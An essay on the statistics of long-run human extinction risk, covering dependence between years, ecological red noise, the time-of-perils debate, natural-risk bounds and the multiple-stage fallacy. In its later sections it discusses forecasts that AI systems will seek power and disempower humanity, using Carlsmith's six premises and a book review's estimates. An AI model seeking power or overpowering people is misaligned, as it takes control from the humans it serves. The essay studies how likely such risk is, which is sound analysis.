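Knowing whether the years are positively or negatively dependent narrows the range. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) studied a strong form of positive dependence in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*. Each year scores 1 if nothing lethal happens in it and 0 otherwise. The years are *associated* if the covariance cannot be negative between any two quantities that never fall when a score changes from 0 to 1. This means that two measures of how well things go never tend to move in opposite directions.

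To see what this implies, take "year 1 is safe" as one quantity and "all the other years are safe" as the other. Their covariance is not negative, so

P(all years safe) ≥ P(year 1 safe) × P(all the other years safe)

Repeating this step for year 2, year 3 and so on shows that the chance of surviving all the years is at least the product of the yearly chances.

Independent quantities are associated, and so are any quantities that never fall as associated ones rise. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) lists both among the basic properties of association, and they make many cases easy to recognise. Suppose each year's outcome depends on a lasting level of safety and on that year's own luck, and that more safety or better luck never makes a year worse. If the level of safety and each year's luck are all independent of one another, the yearly outcomes are associated. A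 shared cause that pushes every year in the same direction therefore never makes surviving all the years less likely than the product of the yearly survival probabilities.

Esary and colleagues wanted this result for engineering. For example, a machine with three components might work as long as any two of them do, so it fails if both components in any of the three pairs fail. If each component independently has a 90 percent chance of working, each pair has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one that works. Multiplying the chances for the three pairs gives 97.03 percent. The machine's true chance of working is 97.2 percent, because the pairs share components and so are not independent.

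The product gives an engineer a lower bound on a machine's reliability, but it doesn't help a pessimist about human survival, who needs an upper bound on the chance of survival.

When events are negatively dependent, multiplying their probabilities can instead give too high a figure. Joag-Dev and Proschan's *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* gives drawing without replacement as an example. Half the cards in a pack are red, so multiplying gives a 3.1 percent chance that five cards drawn from it are all red. The true figure is 2.5 percent, because each red card drawn lowers the share of red cards left in the pack.

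A transition risk, which people face once as they pass through a change, can have this effect on survival. Suppose that humanity is certain to go through one dangerous transition this century, which is equally likely to come in any year and has a 50 percent chance of being fatal. Each year then has a 0.5 percent chance of being fatal, and multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives a 61 percent chance of surviving the century. The true chance is only 50 percent, because each year that passes before the transition makes the remaining years more dangerous.

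### Runs of bad years

In many natural records, one bad year tends to follow another, a pattern known as red noise. Ecologists often say that such runs of bad years make populations more likely to die out, which seems to contradict the result about association. Heino, Ripa and Kaitala (2000), in *Extinction risk under coloured environmental noise*, describe the common intuition that red noise raises the risk because long runs of bad years are unlikely when the years are independent.

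A bad year need not be lethal, so there is no contradiction. Suppose that 10 percent of years are bad and that a population dies out after two bad years in a row. If the weather is independent from year to year, any given year has a 1 percent chance of being the second of a fatal pair. If half of all bad years are followed by another, the correlation raises that yearly risk to 5 percent.

| | Independent weather | Correlated weather |
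|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given year completes a fatal pair | 1% | 5% |
| Product of the yearly chances over a century | 37% | 0.6% |
| True chance of surviving the century | 40% | 6.5% |

Correlated weather makes survival much less likely, as the ecologists' intuition suggests. But in both columns the true chance of survival is higher than the product of the yearly chances, as association implies, and with correlated weather it is about ten times the product. The result about association compares the true chance with the product for the same yearly risks, while the ecologists compare two environments with different yearly risks.

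Ecologists have found that correlation between years sometimes raises extinction risk and sometimes lowers it. *Does red noise increase or decrease extinction risk?* (2006) explains these mixed results by separating two effects. Correlation makes a series of bad years more likely, but it makes a given period less likely to contain any catastrophic years. It lowers extinction risk if single catastrophic years can occur or if the population is very sensitive to its environment. Otherwise it raises the risk.

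Whether correlation between years raises or lowers extinction risk also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Heino and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each setting of a population model. Correlation generally increased extinctions when they kept the size of each year's random shock the same, partly because it let conditions drift much further from normal. But it reduced extinctions over 50 generations when they kept the long-run variability the same.

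According to *Timescale analyses of fluctuations in coexisting populations*, many studies find that red noise, in which conditions change slowly, endangers populations that return smoothly to their normal size, while rapidly alternating conditions endanger those that overshoot it. This pattern rests on models, and *Confounding Environmental Colour and Distribution Shape* reports that common methods of generating red noise also distort how often different conditions occur, so that simulations underestimate the danger of slowly changing environments.

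*Survivorship curves and existential risk* is too sweeping on this point. It treats correlated noise as generally bad and cites a 1996 paper by Ripa and Lundberg, but Heino, Ripa and colleagues list that paper among those that found the opposite. It also makes a useful suggestion about disasters that leave humanity temporarily weaker and more vulnerable to the next one. Over periods much longer than the recovery time, the survival curve is exponential again, with a slightly higher hazard rate. Anyone multiplying chances of survival should therefore choose periods long enough for humanity to recover, although this doesn't remove causes that last for ever.

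### Checking an argument that multiplies

Four questions expose most of the mistakes in arguments of this kind.

1. What could make all the terms true together? For survival it might be a lasting protection, and for extinction a single catastrophe.
2. How probable is that shared cause? The answer sets a minimum for the whole conjunction, as with the safe world.
3. Is each term conditional on the earlier ones, or has somebody reused this year's estimate for the distant future?
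4. Has anybody shown that there is a floor, and how high is it? Whether humanity faces one is a question about the world, which the mathematics can't settle.

The second question is especially demanding for anyone who claims a probability below one in a million. Their total credence in worlds where the event is at least as likely as not must be below two in a million, because the event's overall probability is at least half that total.

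## Whether the risk to humanity can fall low enough

An even chance of lasting a billion years requires an average risk of about one in 1.4 billion a year. Most estimates of the present risk are far higher, so anyone who expects a very long future usually has to expect the risk to fall steeply. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a civilisation that discovers science, gains the power to destroy itself, and either learns to limit that power or dies. He called the dangerous stage the time of perils. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) turns this into the hypothesis that the risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives, and argues that it is probably false.

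### How the risk might fall

Shulman expects the risk of extinction to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could live through the nuclear winter, and small local supply chains could recover from a disruption. Settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. AI systems that reliably serve human interests would block those that don't, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

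He describes each mechanism in about a line, without costs or dates. The mechanisms also share a cause, since nearly all of them depend on technology well ahead of today's. Humanity may gain several protections at about the same time if that technology arrives, and none if it doesn't.

Shulman adds that the world will probably end up in some stable situation, and will bounce around until it does. Suppose that in each century humanity has a chance *a* of becoming permanently safe and a chance *r* of dying out, and that if neither happens it faces the same chances again. Its overall chance x of becoming safe is then

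x = a + (1 − a − r)x, which gives x = a / (a + r)

If humanity has a 1 percent chance of going extinct and a 1 percent chance of becoming safe each century, its overall chance of becoming safe is even. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century instead, that overall chance is less than 5 percent. Shulman thinks the odds are better than even, which in this simple model means that safety must be more likely than extinction in a typical century. Having plenty of time doesn't help, because extinction, like safety, is permanent.

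Some of the present risk may disappear without any new protection. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk recurs for as long as some condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. Building superintelligent AI might instead be a transition risk, because people who survive its arrival may not have to face the same danger again.

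Suppose that this century carries a 10 percent transition risk, which occurs only once, and a 1 percent state risk, which recurs every century. Humanity's chance of surviving a hundred centuries is then 0.9 × 0.99^100, or about 33 percent. Treating this century's combined risk of 10.9 percent as recurring would instead give about 0.001 percent. But the state risk alone would still make survival for a billion years practically impossible, so separating the two kinds of risk solves only part of the problem. If a new dangerous technology appeared every century, the transition risks would also act together like a state risk, even though each occurred only once.

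Rendall accepts that some risk from AI might persist after the transition, unless a benign system gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. He thinks such a system might also neutralise the other dangers. This may be less likely than not, but he doesn't find it wildly unlikely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more formal argument in a 2020 working paper, which Thorstad sets out in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his own paper. It extends an idea from environmental economics. Societies pollute more as they industrialise, but beyond a certain level of wealth they may begin to clean up, because extra consumption matters less to rich people and they have more to lose. Aschenbrenner applies this reasoning to all existential risks, with the formula

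δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

Here δₜ is the risk at time t, δ is a constant, C is the output of consumer goods and H is the output of safety measures. The constant ε sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, and the constant β sets how strongly safety measures lower it. The risk falls whenever β times the growth rate of H exceeds ε times the growth rate of C.

For example, suppose ε and β both equal 1 and the risk starts at 0.1 percent a year. If safety output grows by 2 percent a year and consumption by 1 percent, the risk shrinks by about 1 percent a year. Future hazards then add up to about 0.1, so humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving for ever. If safety output grows by only 1.1 percent a year, the hazards add up to about 1 and the chance drops to 37 percent. If both grow at the same rate, the risk never falls and humanity is certain to die out eventually.

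Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, a society that allocated its resources optimally would invest in safety fast enough to drive the risk towards zero. The risk might rise for several centuries before it fell, as in a time of perils.

### Why Thorstad doubts it

Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that the model describes the dangers people worry about most. In the model, technology raises the risk only when workers use it to produce consumer goods. People who think the present risk is high mostly fear engineered diseases and hostile AI, and these become more dangerous as knowledge advances, even if consumption stays the same. Thorstad argues that the risk may therefore rise as technology becomes far more powerful.

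Safety technology can also be dangerous. An asteroid could cause human extinction, and extra labour would not remove that risk without a way to deflect large asteroids. But Ord and others oppose developing deflection technology, because it could also direct an asteroid towards the Earth. Thorstad also doubts that societies will invest as much as the model requires. Each country bears only part of the global risk and would prefer others to pay for reducing it, and politicians with short terms have little reason to protect the distant future.

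These objections show that Aschenbrenner's theorem doesn't establish that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will keep rising. Some technologies may reduce more danger than they create, and the asteroid example is only one case.

Thorstad also examines the hope, shared by Sagan and Ord, that humanity will grow wiser. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that a world government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's population. For India or China, which each have more than 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He infers that unity could make preventing extinction at most about twenty times as important to those in charge, which is far short of the reduction in risk that a time of perils requires. However, this limit concerns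 their motives. Unity might also reduce the danger directly by ending wars and arms races, though a single world government could make a mistake that affected everybody.

Thorstad argues that preventing extinction has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. In his model, the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and stays at a constant lower level afterwards. The last column of this table gives his estimates of the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the later risk is 0.01 percent per century. The other figures come from multiplying the chances of surviving each century.

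| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it at 20% per century | Chance of surviving it at 1% per century | Value of a tenth less risk this century at 20%, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 98% | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 95% | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 90% | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 82% | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 61% | 0.1 |

Thorstad's text gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and table give 16.

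Thorstad is right that a long dangerous period is fatal if the risk is 20 percent per century. At 1 percent, humanity would probably survive even if it took 5,000 years to reach safety. The risk therefore has to fall soon only if it is very high now, as many of his opponents believe.

How far the risk must fall depends on the aim. A later risk of 0.01 percent per century gives humanity about a million more years on average, which is enough to make prevention valuable in Thorstad's model. But it leaves practically no chance of surviving a billion years, which would require a risk about a thousand times lower. The risk must also stay low, because three centuries in which it returned to 20 percent would cut the chance of surviving that long roughly in half.

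Settling other planets may take too long to help people who face a high risk now. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at one in six, and the natural risk at only one in 10,000. Complete protection from asteroids and volcanoes would therefore lower the total by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could control all life on Earth and then be defeated by a few colonists on Mars. He grants that people scattered across distant star systems might have years to prepare for a spreading catastrophe, since nothing can travel faster than light. But he expects it to take many millennia to gain this protection.

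In a footnote in both versions of the paper, Thorstad mentions that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk, but he sets this possibility aside as too large a subject for the paper. Rendall relies on something very similar, and Shulman's AI police would do part of the same job. Thorstad's objections to the arguments from wisdom, economic growth and space settlement don't refute this argument, though its supporters still have to show that such an entity is likely and would remain safe.

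### What past survival reveals about natural dangers

Even if humanity learned to control its own technology, natural dangers might keep the risk of extinction too high. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimate the natural risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume a constant extinction rate and reject any rate that would have made humanity's survival so far very unlikely. The result depends on the date from which they count that survival and on how unlikely it must be for them to reject a rate.

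| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

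The true natural risk is therefore almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. If the whole genus faced the same rate, it is probably below one in 870,000. These are upper limits, and the risk could be far lower. By the same method, people would need a survival record of about 2.3 billion years to show that the annual risk is probably below one in a billion.

This record might be misleading, because nobody would be here to examine it if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by supposing that humans must reach some stage, such as developing language or science, before they can study their own past. If extinction were very likely, the few human species that reached that stage would mostly have done so unusually quickly, and would look back on a short history. For example, if the stage took a million years on average but extinction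 usually came within a thousand, the survivors would typically find a record of only about a thousand years.

In their simplest model, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly the stage tends to arrive. A long record of survival stops being evidence of low risk only if it was almost impossible for the stage to arrive early. If the stage always took exactly 200,000 years, every species able to study its past would find a record at least that long, even if nearly all the others had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed schedule implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

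The limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, human-made climate change and AI. They don't fully cover natural dangers that modern life makes worse, such as a disease that spreads by air travel. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, those odds imply an extinction risk for that year of more than four times the limit of one in 14,000.

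### Looking for a floor

A risk floor has to hold whatever people do, so a natural disaster that would kill people today doesn't necessarily create one. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike the Earth about once every 6 million years, or more than 160 times in a billion years, but people might learn to deflect them or survive the impacts. *An upper bound* also lists a gamma-ray burst, a blast of radiation from space, about once every 170 million years. If every such burst were fatal, humanity would have about a 0.3 percent chance of lasting a billion years. If one in ten were fatal, the chance would be 56 percent. People living around many stars might survive every burst.

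Vacuum decay is harder to escape. In this hypothetical event, empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and destroy everything it reached. *An upper bound* cites work by Tegmark and Bostrom suggesting that this happens less than once in a billion years. At exactly that rate, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a billion years. The true rate could be much lower, or zero if the event is impossible.

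Cotton-Barratt thought that, on current understanding, any minimum level of risk from outside civilisation depends on events such as vacuum decay, and perhaps on gamma-ray bursts while humanity lives in one region of space. He considered the resulting rates very low and thought it fairly plausible that the unavoidable risk is that small, though there could also be dangers that nobody has observed or understood.

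He considered political dangers harder to bound. One can sketch stable political systems only in a rough, fairytale way, and some of them would be horrific to live under. He found it at least somewhat plausible that a system could be both extremely stable and desirable. This is far from evidence that people will build one. But a pessimist who wants to use the risk-floor proof would have to show that political failure has a fixed minimum rate, and nobody has shown this.

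### Civilisation, species or life itself

One can also estimate the risk from how long similar things last. People disagree about which things are similar enough, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem. AGB's halving rule gives very different answers depending on what one counts.

| What has survived | Approximate age | Chance of lasting another billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation | 10,000 years | 0.001% |
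| The human species | 200,000 years | 0.02% |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 0.2% |
| Intelligent life, on a generous definition | 500 million years | 33% |
| Life on Earth | 3.5 billion years | 78% |

The older groups give better odds, but life on Earth could last another billion years with only bacteria left. The halving rule doesn't determine which row to use, and that choice changes the answer far more than most disagreements about present risk would.

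The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar rule by assuming that we observe most things at a random point in their lifetimes. *Theories and Models* reports his conclusion that humanity will, with 95 percent confidence, last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Those limits are 1/39 of the species' current age and 39 times that age. The same method gives civilisation about 260 to 390,000 years. A billion years is far outside both ranges, but the method leaves out everything people know about asteroids, weapons and possible defences.

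All of these calculations assume that things become safer as they age. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (Žliobaitė, 2024) describes how to test this by plotting how many members of a group survive to each age. If older members are safer, the curve may follow a power law, as AGB's rule does. If age makes no difference, the curve is exponential. If members wear out, the number alive may fall in a roughly straight line, so that a growing share of those remaining dies in each period.

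The biologist Leigh Van Valen found in 1973 that the fossil record commonly fits the exponential pattern. His law of constant extinction states that a species' chance of dying out in the next period doesn't depend on how long it has existed, provided that its ecological circumstances are the same. He explained this by endless competition, in which "no species can ever win, and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers". Žliobaitė tested the law on fossil genera of even-toed hoofed mammals, such as antelopes, pigs and hippos. The exponential fitted best, and most other mammalian orders showed the same pattern.

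Historical societies don't clearly support the halving rule either. In *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, Sivadas notes Samuel Arbesman's 2011 finding that the lifespans of past civilisations seem to follow an exponential distribution. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) describes a study in which Scheffer and colleagues examined hundreds of premodern states and found that they became more fragile with age. But people usually survive the collapse of a state, so its lifespan is a poor guide to human extinction.

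Van Valen's law suggests that a species isn't safer just because it is old. The law allows risk to differ between species, and Žliobaitė notes that ecology and environment can still affect which ones die out. *An upper bound* suggests that humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat many foods. Humans can also deliberately change their circumstances, which hoofed mammals could not.

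In his reply to Thorstad, Ord offered a more hopeful comparison with the nautilus, a shelled relative of the octopus whose lineage has survived for about 500 million years. No complex species has lasted a billion years, partly because complex life hasn't existed that long, but Ord concluded that risks comparable to one in a billion per year occur in nature.

The record is not long enough to show a risk quite that low. By the method in *An upper bound*, surviving 500 million years makes a risk above about one in 217 million a year unlikely. At that risk, the chance of surviving a billion years is 1 percent. Ord also chose the nautilus because its lineage had lasted, which introduces survivorship bias. If a thousand animal families each faced a risk of one in 100 million a year, about seven would last 500 million years by luck. Each of those would have less than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting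 another billion.

Luck alone can't explain the nautilus's survival, though, because at a typical mammal species' extinction rate of roughly one in a million a year, a lineage would have almost no chance of lasting 500 million years. The nautilus is therefore good evidence that a lineage can face a far lower risk than a mammal species does. Ord acknowledged that the nautilus family may have lasted this long without any single species doing so. A family survives as long as any of its species does, so the comparison is more useful to someone who would count humanity's descendants as humanity.

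### Many lines of descent and one shared disaster

A group can outlast its members if they don't all die for the same reason. Cotton-Barratt illustrated this with a population in which each individual has an average of 1.1 descendants in the next generation. The number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of chance events, and each individual's number is independent of everyone else's.

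Let q be the chance that one founder's line eventually dies out. This happens if the founder has no children or if the line of every child dies out. Averaging over the possible numbers of children gives

q = e^(1.1(q − 1))

The true probability is the smaller solution, about 0.82; the other solution is 1. A single founder's line will therefore probably die out, and there is a one in three chance that the founder has no children. With ten founders, the chance that every line dies out is 0.82 to the power of 10, or about 14 percent. With 100 founders, it is about four in a billion. Once the population has grown large, it is almost certain to survive forever.

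Multiplying the probabilities supports the optimist here, and it is correct because the example assumes the lines are independent. Cotton-Barratt immediately added that the model is clearly too optimistic, since it leaves out crises that affect everyone in a generation. Suppose each generation also has a one in a million chance of a disaster that kills the whole population. With generations of 25 years, a billion years contains 40 million generations, and the chance of surviving them all is at most e^(−40), or about 4 × 10^-18. For an even chance of surviving that long, the risk of such a disaster would have to be below about one in 58 million per generation.

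In Sandberg and Armstrong's analysis of backup copies, a slowly growing number of copies is enough for a chance of permanent survival, unless one event can destroy them all. Settling different planets is the obvious way to make copies of humanity, but more settlements could also create more places for a shared disaster to begin.

Suppose each settlement has an independent 1 percent chance per century of a disaster that destroys it, and one such disaster in a thousand spreads to every settlement. Survivors replace lost settlements before the next century.

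| Number of settlements | Chance of losing all of them in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

With three settlements the risk is about 300 times lower than with one, because it is unlikely that all three will suffer local disasters in the same century. Beyond three, the risk rises, since every new settlement is another possible source of a disaster that spreads. With a thousand settlements, the risk is as high as with one.

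Real settlements need not behave like this. Distance could make disasters much less likely to spread, and people could quarantine a settlement in trouble. But some writers Thorstad cites think space settlement would increase existential risk, for instance by contributing to military conflict. Whether settlement makes humanity safe therefore depends mainly on how well it keeps one group's mistakes and weapons from harming the others.

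### How small a chance is enough

Ord agreed with Thorstad that surviving a billion years requires an average risk of roughly one in a billion a year. He denied that this undermines Bostrom's estimate of the value of preventing extinction. Bostrom needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that the risk will fall to that level or below, and Ord's best guess of that chance was much higher. The person preventing a catastrophe today doesn't have to cause the later fall in risk, as long as it might happen.

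The arithmetic supports him. If the risk has a one in a million chance of falling to one in a billion a year, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is at least about 3.7 × 10^-7, which is 37 times the 10^-8 in Thorstad's calculation. Ord made a similar point about Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that humanity would last another million years. A one in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus lineage would by itself contribute 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifetime.

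This reply is much weaker than a claim that humanity will probably survive. Ord said that such estimates get much of their value from unlikely, extremely long futures, and that people might reasonably hesitate to compare options that way. He also thought it more contentious to assume the risk will stay high than to assume it will fall. Another participant asked why, and called this the main point of disagreement.

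Better statistics may not soon settle whether the risk can fall low enough. In a 2026 paper, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years, combining survey forecasts of extinction by 2100 with three kinds of model. One had a time of perils, another had several competing routes to collapse, and the third made the hazard depend on how technology and governance develop. The central estimates ranged from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, nearly all because of the choice of model. The natural background rate was the only quantity with a direct empirical basis.

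If the risk falls, people will still have to keep it low. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a diminishing share of a finite budget of risk. For example, this century might be allowed a risk of 5 percent and the next 2.5 percent, with the allowance halving every century. The risks would add up to 10 percent, so humanity would have at least a 90 percent chance of surviving forever. But after twenty centuries the allowance would be less than one in ten million, and a generation could exceed it without ever finding out.

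## The opposite argument, that catastrophe needs too many steps

Optimists also multiply probabilities, because several things usually have to go wrong before a danger can destroy humanity. If a catastrophe needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of all five is about 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is about 3 percent. A person can therefore find every step believable and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

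This is often good reasoning. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge several things more likely together than one of them is alone, and writing out the steps guards against this mistake. Writing them out also exposes hidden assumptions. Someone who fears that AI will take over the world has to explain why an AI system would seek power and, separately, how it would get enough. Two people who disagree about the conclusion can compare their lists and find the step they disagree about.

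### Six premises and five stages

Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to the danger that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the claim into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, to do the same. Their figures from May 2023 appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, gave much higher figures in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

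| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan strategically by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
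| They go on to disempower practically all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| **All six, multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** | **30%** |

Lifland and Carlsmith differ by at most a factor of two on any premise, but their final estimates differ by a factor of six. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the next two. Estimating each premise separately therefore showed where they disagreed, which comparing only the final figures would have hidden.

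When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the chance that all six premises were true, the answer was 1 percent, five times the product. This is weak evidence that multiplying pulls estimates down, because each figure in the table is the median of a group, and perhaps nobody in the group gave all six figures. The product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of each person's own product. If three people give a pair of premises 90 and 10 percent, 50 and 50 percent, and 10 and 90 percent, the product of the medians is 25 percent, but the median of their own products is 9 percent.

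A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report.

Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with modern methods would kill everybody. He lists five things that could prevent this. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, quotes the estimates in a critical reply:

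- a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents
- a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough
- a 70 percent chance that better methods succeed if ordinary training fails
- a 60 percent chance that people notice a near miss and shut the dangerous systems down
- a 20 percent chance that even a hostile superintelligence couldn't overpower humanity

The chance that all five protections fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog considers himself an optimist, but he doesn't find this reassuring because he thinks it makes a reader more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

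### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that arguments of this form regularly produce probabilities that are far too low, and in 2016 he named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver described "six stages of doom" that awaited Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. A commenter in *Architects for TRUMP*, an online discussion from January 2016, recalled that Silver had given Trump a 2 percent chance, which is close to the 1.6 percent that six stages at 50 percent each would give. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

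One wrong forecast proves little, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's case depends on his account of how the estimate went wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes that account at length and answers it. Yudkowsky had used one of Kaufman's own blog posts as an especially bad example. In it, Kaufman had multiplied probabilities to get a low chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work.

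Yudkowsky's first complaint is about conditioning. Someone estimating the chance that Trump survives the fifth stage has to imagine a Trump who has already survived four. That Trump would have beaten his rivals repeatedly, and whatever made him popular in the early stages would probably still be helping him. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead imagined the Trump of August 2015 arriving at each later stage.

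Kaufman replied that he had conditioned. His estimate of the chance that a cryonics company would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed first. But he accepted a subtler version of the complaint, that even people who try to condition may not go far enough, because imagining that several surprising things have happened rarely changes their minds as much as seeing them happen would. He called this a real drawback and a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

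Bentham's Bulldog also says that he conditioned on the failure of the earlier protections, and he agrees that Silver's stages were closely connected. Harms still objects because Bentham's Bulldog elsewhere defends his low figure by saying that, on an outside view, many steps of the argument are uncertain. Harms illustrates the problem with assigning a vaguely reasonable number to each step. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and a forecaster with no special knowledge of 2093 thinks a 99 percent chance of surviving that year sounds about right. Using that figure for every year gives a 63 percent chance that AI kills everybody.

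This is again the pessimist's argument that multiplies yearly chances together. Harms, himself a pessimist about AI, offers it as an example of bad reasoning. It leaves out the evidence from 67 years of survival.

The same problem may affect the second and third protections in the review. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that making AI safe is easy. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 90 percent chance of working, and if it is hard, they each have a 10 percent chance. Each on its own then has a 70 percent chance of working, as in Bentham's Bulldog's list. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that better methods work drops to 30 percent. Replacing his second 70 percent with 30 percent raises the overall estimate from 2.6 to 6 percent.

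He may already have allowed for this. If so, he must think that better methods are as promising after ordinary training has failed as ordinary training is now. That could be right, since researchers would have learned from the failure and might have capable AI systems to help them.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that a catastrophe may not need all the listed steps. The product gives the chance of reaching the outcome by one route, so the total chance must be at least as high. The difference varies greatly. Kaufman could think of only one serious alternative to his route for cryonics, the physical repair of a frozen body, and gave it less than 0.1 percent. Lifland put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35 to 40 percent, and the chance of one through the six premises at 30 percent.

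Harms notes that Bentham's Bulldog also gives an 8 percent chance to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Adding this to the 2.6 percent from the five-stage calculation gives a total of over 10 percent, about three quarters of it from misuse.

The third complaint is that people like to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, even if the audience chooses the numbers. Someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true must give them an average of about 98 percent each, and saying this six times in a row sounds arrogant.

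Linch suggests keeping probabilities for new questions between 10 and 90 percent. Applying that range to every step of a long argument forces people to be confident that the steps are not all true. If no step can be given more than 90 percent, the probability that all the steps are true is at most about 53 percent for six steps and about 12 percent for twenty, whatever the evidence.

Yudkowsky adds that sceptics have a motive to list more steps. Kaufman denied having one. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up. He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75 percent chance of failure.

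### Whether to stop multiplying

The chain rule always holds, and nothing in Yudkowsky's account contradicts it. A critic who says a particular estimate commits the fallacy therefore still has to say which probability is wrong or which route is missing.

Carlsmith took a similar view when readers raised the objection. He agreed that it deserved attention but didn't think people should stop dividing claims into parts, because they can overlook how many things an undivided claim requires. To reduce the danger, he added an appendix in which he restates the argument with fewer premises and considers reasons the conclusion might be false as well as reasons it might be true.

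He also considered routes on which some of his premises are false. Almost any AI takeover would involve the last three premises, so the most likely exceptions were those in which people had little incentive to build the systems, or built dangerous ones that didn't look attractive. He doubted that the exceptions he could think of made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be twice the product, or about 10 percent. He treated all these numbers as rough, and his range for the risk ran from 0.1 to 40 percent.

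Kaufman thinks the method usually helps. His evidence is the sales funnel, in which a business estimates how many people will see an advertisement, how many of those will click, and how many of those will buy. He says such estimates do much better than guessing the final number directly. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had given two examples of the method failing, one of which was Kaufman's own disputed post.

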